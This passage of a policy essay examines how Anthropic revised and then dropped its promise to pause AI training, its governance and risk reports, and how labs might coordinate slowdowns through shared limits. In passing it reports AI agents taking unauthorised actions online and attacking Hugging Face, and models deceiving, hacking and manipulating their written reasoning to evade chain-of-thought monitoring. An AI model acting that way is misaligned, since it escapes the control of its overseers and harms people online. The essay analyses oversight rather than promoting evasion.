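Several kinds of evidence would therefore weaken the bet. A treaty with working inspections would lower q. Independent testers might find that Anthropic's models were no safer than its rivals'. Or it might turn out that the company had sped up the race. Some prominent safety researchers who recently broke with Anthropic believe it has, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei replies that the company's record supports the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of good faith, but they don't show whether the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

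Anthropic came closest to naming such evidence in a 2023 essay on its safety views. The company described pessimistic scenarios in which no technique makes advanced AI safe, and said its job would then be to prove this and sound the alarm. It warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, but did not say what they would be. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than anything in OpenAI's charter, because it treats stopping as something the company might do. But he does not say what test result would change that belief, and the people who hold it would also be the ones to decide that it was wrong.

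### What the policy said about pausing

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels needed better protection against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

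This was a better stopping rule than DuPont's, because Anthropic described many of the safeguards in advance and its staff could check whether they were in place. But it did not require Anthropic to reconsider the goal, since training could resume as soon as the safeguards were ready.

| Version | In force from | On stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | A temporary pause if safeguards fall behind |
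| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the pause and ties it to named capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Keeps the pause but narrows the security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause; adds risk reports, a safety roadmap and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of risk reports |
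| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Keeps the structure of version 3.0 |

The change of May 2025 attracted much less attention than the one in 2026, but it is awkward for Anthropic. The revised ASL-3 standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill trying to steal a model. Anthropic still promised to pause, but it had made the condition for continuing easier to meet. Eight days after the change took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to ASL-3.

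In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise itself. Firstpost quotes the company as saying that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause training or delay releases when its safeguards lagged behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic changed the safeguards it thinks adequate for very capable models from a rule for itself into advice for all AI companies, in a chapter called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety".

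Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This follows from the company's founding bet, since a lab well ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead. But Anthropic's leaders judge both conditions themselves, and a lab in a close race can nearly always doubt that it is ahead.

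The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish regular risk reports, in which it argues that its models are acceptably safe, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which outsiders can check its progress. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic had met two of the first goals by April. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

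### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years with the policy had shown its benefits and shortcomings. It said the capability thresholds were harder to apply than expected, and that a single company might be unable to meet the security requirements for later models without help from governments. In comments to the press, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

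These reasons support different changes. An ambiguous threshold should be made clearer. If a security requirement is impossible to meet, the original rule would have the company wait until it can be met, which is presumably the purpose of a promise to pause. Only competition is a reason to drop the pause altogether. That reason has some force, because in 2023 Anthropic could reasonably hope that governments would soon bind its rivals too, and by 2026 they clearly had not.

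In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments in favour of "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks. He still prefers openly admitting this to breaking the commitments quietly or changing them just before a release. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, arguing that the old promise read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written that it depended on other companies making similar promises if that had always been the case.

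That is mostly right, but the earlier versions contained exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. A careful reader could have seen well before 2026 that the promise was weakening, though someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the headline commitment probably had not read it that way.

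### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake would have power over the company. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public, divide control among five classes of shares:

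| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no other general vote |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote a share |
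| N | Mainly business partners | None in most cases |

The Trust can in principle replace the chief executive through its directors, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023. A board it had appointed could also refuse to approve a new model or a change of strategy. The trustees cannot halt a training run themselves. Since April 2026 they have been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This makes them more likely to hear about a problem in time to act.

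Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, trustees who wanted to end the pursuit of powerful AI would need the support of at least one of those groups. Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the trustees in a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff prevailed over its directors by threatening to leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain power once enough founders have left, but he sees it as a body more for good governance than for AI safety.

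The listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company issued the founders' special share just before the sale, so new shareholders cannot vote the founders out, whether for slowing down or for refusing to.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore defend a costly pause in court more easily than an ordinary company's could. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Before Anthropic went public, they needed 2% of its shares, worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation Bloomberg reported in June. Now $2 million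 worth is enough, so a worried investor can challenge the directors much more easily.

Mowshowitz reads what Anthropic told investors as an offer to accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. He thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The business plan's reliance on recursive self-improvement is also in tension with what Amodei had written a month earlier, that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company can hold both positions, but if Amodei ever decided against pursuing recursive self-improvement, he would have to tell shareholders that the company had dropped the plan they invested in.

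### The risk report and the first pause

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that slower AI development might benefit the world if the company's global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic had also said it would not need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

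Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, argues that catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder problems. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This matters for any decision to continue, because an argument of this kind covers the models a company already has, and the danger may come from the next one.

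Anthropic now rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors. This was the most serious thing in the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

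The old promise to pause was still in force for about nine of those eleven months. Whether the gap broke the old policy depends on how the policy treated contractors. Either way, the gap shows that any rule requiring a company to stop when its safeguards fail depends on somebody noticing the failure. It also weakens the claim that Anthropic need not pause while its safeguards hold, since some of them did not hold for most of a year.

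But outsiders know about the missing filters only because Anthropic told them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because the company revealed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The new policy seems to have weakened the company's obligations while improving what the public can find out.

About two weeks later, Anthropic halted some reinforcement learning after its agents, in test environments, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the halt as temporary. Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause, but it halted this training for roughly the kind of reason it had once written down for pausing.

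METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the risk report twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the second review, Anthropic shared extensive private data and could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

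Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. It estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At that rate, a threshold that seems distant can be out of date within a few months. Under version 2 of the policy, METR's finding would have immediately raised the question of whether Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards or pause, but now it mainly leads to a disagreement about whether a report is correct.

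### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that if democratic countries stopped or slowed AI development, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them not to. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz wrote that readers should already take for granted that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence.

By September Amodei thought labs had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for the change. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved so badly that he feared a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

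He also explains why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then were too simple for anyone to learn much from studying their alignment, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two because current models can deceive, cheat and hack. He names the evidence that changed his view, but his argument has the uncomfortable implication that a pause becomes worth having only once models are capable enough to be dangerous.

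Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic took only the first of his three steps on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments.

On 30 November he went further. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone stealing the model would want. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical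 staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing a month earlier had ruled out slowing down alone, so the company did more than it had led investors to expect. A six-week delay is significant because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than the quarter before. If the delay set that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than it would have been without the delay. The loss is probably smaller, because customers can keep buying the current models. Anthropic can also afford the delay more easily than OpenAI could, because it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and was already taking in more cash than it spent.

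Anthropic's share price rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it made a disaster or harsh regulation less likely. Either way, their reaction is evidence against the common assumption that shareholders will never tolerate caution, though a permanent limit on capability would test their tolerance much more.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One asked on StanislavKrym's post whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. Anthropic tracks how it divides its computing power, so the embedded evaluators could help settle this by checking whether the share used for training new models fell in December. If it did, the delay was more than a gap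 in the schedule.

Amodei also wants a law that would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

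### Whether the promise was ever binding

Critics charge that a commitment never bound a company that rewrites it as the time to honour it approaches. Anthropic's defenders can answer that people who wrote rules for AI in 2023 knew very little about it. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely being able to write sensible code to writing most of the code at the leading labs. A rule from the start of that period is unlikely to still fit at the end. DuPont's promise, too, might have worked better if somebody had revised it to specify how much ozone loss would count.

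Both sides may be right about the same document. A promise that a company can rewrite binds it only while rewriting the promise would harm the company more than keeping it. Suppose that in 2023 a pause would have done Anthropic 2 units of harm, and losing trust by breaking its word would have done 3. It would have paused, and the promise was sincere. If by 2026 a pause would do 10 units of harm and losing trust would still do 3, the company would rewrite the promise, and could do this without anyone having lied. The promise stops binding as the company grows, which is also when its models become more dangerous.

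The reply about ignorance is most convincing for revisions that make a rule more precise, or that could have made it either stricter or looser. Naming the dangerous capabilities in 2024 and adding outside reviews in 2026 were improvements of this kind. The reply is much less convincing for the May 2025 change to the security standard, which made the standard easier to meet days before Anthropic needed it. It also doesn't explain the removal of the pause in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that rivals would keep going, but it can hardly have learned that in 2026, since it was founded on the belief that powerful AI was coming anyway.

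The pauses of August and November are the best evidence for the defence, because Anthropic held back when no general rule required it to. They suggest that its leaders' judgement matters more than the text of the policy, which is reassuring only while outsiders trust those leaders. The founders' 50.1% will keep that judgement with the same few people. Anthropic may extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but when Amodei announced the delay, he did not say how much progress would be enough.

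## Joint limits and the argument that no lab can stop alone

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause mainly because its rivals would keep going. People at other labs also argue that if one company stops, its customers and researchers will move to a competitor, which will build the same systems a few months later and may take less care. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not claiming the field as a whole should greatly speed up this research.

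If he is right, sensible people at each lab could together bring about a result none of them wants. But the argument is about incentives, and it holds only for some estimates of the risk.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to continue towards superintelligence or stop. Leaving the danger aside, a lab that continues alone wins the market and gets 10, while the lab that stopped gets 2. Each lab gets 5 if both continue and 6 if both stop, because stopping together avoids the cost of the race and they can still sell their existing models. A catastrophe would reduce each lab's payoff by 100, whichever lab caused it, so each percentage point of risk lowers both labs' expected payoffs by 1. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows one lab's expected payoff under three estimates of the risk.

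| Risk if one continues / if both do | Both stop | It continues alone | It stops alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% / 6% | 6 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| 5% / 10% | 6 | 5 | −3 | −5 |

At 1% and 2%, a lab does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops. It gets 9 instead of 6 if the rival stops, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival continues. Both labs therefore continue and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped. The race argument describes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is worth little unless somebody enforces it, because each lab gains by breaking it.

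At 5% and 6%, continuing alone is no longer worth the risk, so a lab should stop if it is sure its rival will stop, and continue if it expects the rival to continue. Each lab therefore needs confidence that the other will stop. If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 6q − 3(1 − q) and continuing is worth 5q − (1 − q), so stopping is better when q is above two-thirds.

At 5% and 10%, a lab should stop whatever its rival does. Stopping alone is bad, but joining in is worse.

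Two thresholds separate the three cases. If its rival stops, a lab should stop too when continuing alone would create a risk above 4%. If its rival continues, the lab should still stop when joining in would add more than 3 percentage points of risk. The race argument therefore depends on the lab's own estimate of the risk, especially how much it thinks it would add.

A lab can believe the total danger is enormous and still continue. If one lab creates a risk of 40% and two create 42%, the second lab adds only 2 points by joining and may still benefit. Anthropic's founding bet goes further, since a lab that believes it makes the race safer thinks its participation lowers the total risk. Extra competitors make the problem worse. Five labs that each add 2 points together create a risk of 10%, yet each can say that its own withdrawal would hardly help.

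The answer also depends on whose losses the labs count. If their leaders included harm to other people and put the cost of a catastrophe at 1,000, both thresholds would fall to a tenth of their size, and each lab should stop alone even at risks of 1% and 2%. Fear of a dictatorship has the opposite effect. Amodei warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 2, a lab should join in unless joining adds more than 15 percentage points of risk.

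Labs may also disagree about how large the risks are. If one lab believes they are 1% and 2% and another believes they are 5% and 10%, the first carries on even after the second stops, so the least worried lab decides how much risk everyone faces.

Real labs decide again every few months whether to stop, so stopping alone is less hopeless than it looks in the table. At 5% and 6%, a lab that stops for one round while its rival continues loses 2. If the rival then follows its example and both stop for even one round, the first lab gains 7. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this is above 2 in 7, or about 29%, as long as the lab does not fall permanently behind. This would be one reason to want voluntary slowdowns to become common until labs have shared safety standards, as Pachocki hopes they will.

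### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, soon after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option of gaining time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

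They therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They want a slowdown to be possible but do not yet ask for one.

This allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he did not favour stopping, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that signing did not mean agreement.

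The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz gives 1,224 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders. So did Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist.

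OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said only that AI might advance so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, which left OpenAI free to continue as before.

An early tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. With so few signatures, it is weak evidence of what most staff think, and many may not have seen it by then. It is better evidence of what the leadership thinks, because senior people signed at a much higher rate. Many of them evidently believe they are in a race that they would like to slow but cannot slow alone.

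Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to destroy humanity if anyone builds it soon, thought the letter was far too soft. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could make possible. Almost all of that range is above 4%, the risk at which a lab in the game should stop if its rival does.

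Mowshowitz replies that the letter's vagueness was deliberate and won signatures that a blunter letter would have lost. He is probably right. Stopping together would also require the tools for slowing down together. But the signatories write of realising AI's potential, so they could support the letter without treating ending the project as an option.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI when he left, has a more ambitious plan. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he wrote with colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes delaying superintelligence. They also estimated how likely the world was to follow each of several courses. The letter made Kokotajlo noticeably more hopeful, although he stresses that his numbers are guesses.

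### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

Labs that want to slow down together need to know how far each has got. Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) argues for comparing them by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 in this case.

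OpenAI published its own models' losses for the first time. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) says that OpenAI measured the losses on its internal source code. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

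| Model | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Differences on this measure look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on it. He does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and acknowledges that labs may not be testing for them.

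Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A successor would address a weakness he described in September, when he wrote that OpenAI could rely on such monitoring less and less because models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing it down.

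The proposal has the right form for a stopping rule. Labs would set a measurable limit in advance, along with a milestone they must reach before exceeding it, whereas OpenAI ended its September pause when it felt confident enough. But the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. He also does not say who would decide whether a lab had reached the milestone.

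Publishing the figures still had a downside for OpenAI, because they show competitors where it stands. Altman called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

### What a limit on prediction would miss

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

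According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan points out that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. One reason, Davidmanheim explains, is that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one lab divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90 per token. If the other divides it into 130, its model's loss is 0.69 per token, and that model appears to have reached Pachocki's window even though it is no better.

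Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly answered that adjustments would be easy. The labs would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Two labs that wanted an agreement could probably solve these practical problems.

The second objection is harder to answer. Loss measures only pretraining, and models also improve a great deal afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the overall capability scores that Kaplan used to show this. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

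| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit might have stopped very little else for years. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would matter more now than in 2024.

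Labs could also get round the limit. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as useful. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed limit could push labs towards this more dangerous kind of training.

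Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, so capabilities could jump when the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He would prefer caps on computing power, or a mandatory delay before labs use new models. However, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained them with fewer operations than that, according to 凤凰网科技.

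Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These additional measures are more directly related to the danger, but a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability from its testers.

Even with a perfect measure, the labs would have to choose a safe limit without knowing at what point models become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

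### Where the other labs stand

OpenAI and Anthropic could not control the pace of frontier AI development by themselves even if they agreed on a measure, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also train large models.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. His senior colleagues Sekhon and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety, signed the July letter. Meta's chief AI scientist also signed, but Zuckerberg wants to give superintelligence to everyone.

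Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company would not continue to develop a system that could escape human control. He did not make this conditional on what rivals did, and he did not say how the company would identify such a system.

Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing from the letter. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), xAI's owner, Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September, but that did not commit xAI to anything. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month.

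These positions differ more in their commitments than in their wording. Several lab leaders accept that slowing down might be right, but none has promised to do so on a date or at a capability level that also binds the others. If the least worried lab determines the level of risk, an agreement that leaves out even one lab may achieve little.

### Governments and the pace of AI

The signatories of the July letter had asked the American government for help. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories, but not Microsoft.

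The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised not to stifle AI. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

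In the game, a moral commitment could be enough at the middle risk estimate, where labs want to stop if they trust each other to do the same. It would fail at estimates of 1% and 2%, where each lab gains by cheating. A government could change that by cutting the payoff of any lab that continued by more than 3. Each lab would then do better to stop, whatever its rival did.

The government is also best placed to deal with two obstacles that the labs cannot remove, antitrust law and China. Competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump resisted joint work even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents,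 which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help them manage an accident but would not limit what either country builds.

American states have gone further than the federal government in some ways. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one. Such laws help outsiders see what labs are doing, but they do not set a common pace for AI development, and a state cannot make an agreement with China.

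Karpf objects to letting the labs lead this discussion at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A joint limit can benefit the leader by stopping others from catching up. The proposal could still be sincere and right, and a lab that was behind would have a selfish reason to oppose it. These interests are a good reason to have someone without a stake in the race choose the limit. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs more easily once a treaty bound its competitors too.

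### Whether "if the others stop" counts as reconsideration

A lab's offer to stop if its rivals do doesn't show whether the lab has reconsidered the goal or has set a condition it expects nobody to meet. At all three risk estimates in the game, a lab prefers both labs stopping to both continuing, so every lab can sincerely call for a joint stop, even one that would cheat as soon as the others had stopped.

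The offer means more if the lab says which rivals must join and what proof it would accept, and then helps to meet those conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic took a modest step of this kind when they published their loss curves, giving each other information that labs normally keep secret. An offer is closer to a refusal if it requires every developer in the world to stop first and doesn't suggest how to check that they have.

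Pachocki proposes a series of limits, and labs would move past each one once their monitoring had improved. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman likewise ask for limits that bind every lab. These are offers to build superintelligence more slowly, and a lab could observe every limit without ever reconsidering whether to build it.

Competition explains Anthropic's speed better than it explains its goal of building powerful AI. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a stop or a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. A treaty with reliable inspections would remove the first reason and make stopping feasible. The other two would remain, so Anthropic would presumably still want to build powerful AI without a race.

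Anthropic and OpenAI also reject the strongest version of the race argument, that no lab can stop alone. Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in building AI safely, and he did not make this conditional on what anyone else did. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed. According to Stanciuc, Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. In the autumn of 2026, each lab halted some of its work on its own, though only for days or weeks.

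They therefore accept that at some level of danger a lab should stop whatever the others do, as in the last row of the game, but they have not said where that level lies. A lab could publish its estimate of the risk its own work adds and the level of risk at which it would stop alone. Critics could then dispute the estimate, and the lab's leaders would find it harder to cite their rivals as a reason to continue regardless of the evidence.

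## Arrangements that could keep the goal open to question

Even if a lab published the level of risk at which it would stop alone, people inside it would still have to admit that the risk had become that high. Management researchers have spent decades testing ways to make such admissions easier, mostly in decisions about failing products and bad loans. Labs and governments now use several of these methods for decisions about individual models. Some could also be used to decide whether a lab should pursue superintelligence at all, if the people running these methods were asked that question.

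### Who writes the stopping rule

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people out of losing projects. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the person deciding, setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the outcome.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives deciding whether to keep a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives kept it, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information would have dropped it. Giving the executives better information or asking them at launch to write their own stopping rule made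 little difference, and some later ignored the rule they had written. A rule that someone else had set in advance worked much better.

This is discouraging for the labs, because they write their own rules, as DuPont did when it made its promise on CFCs.

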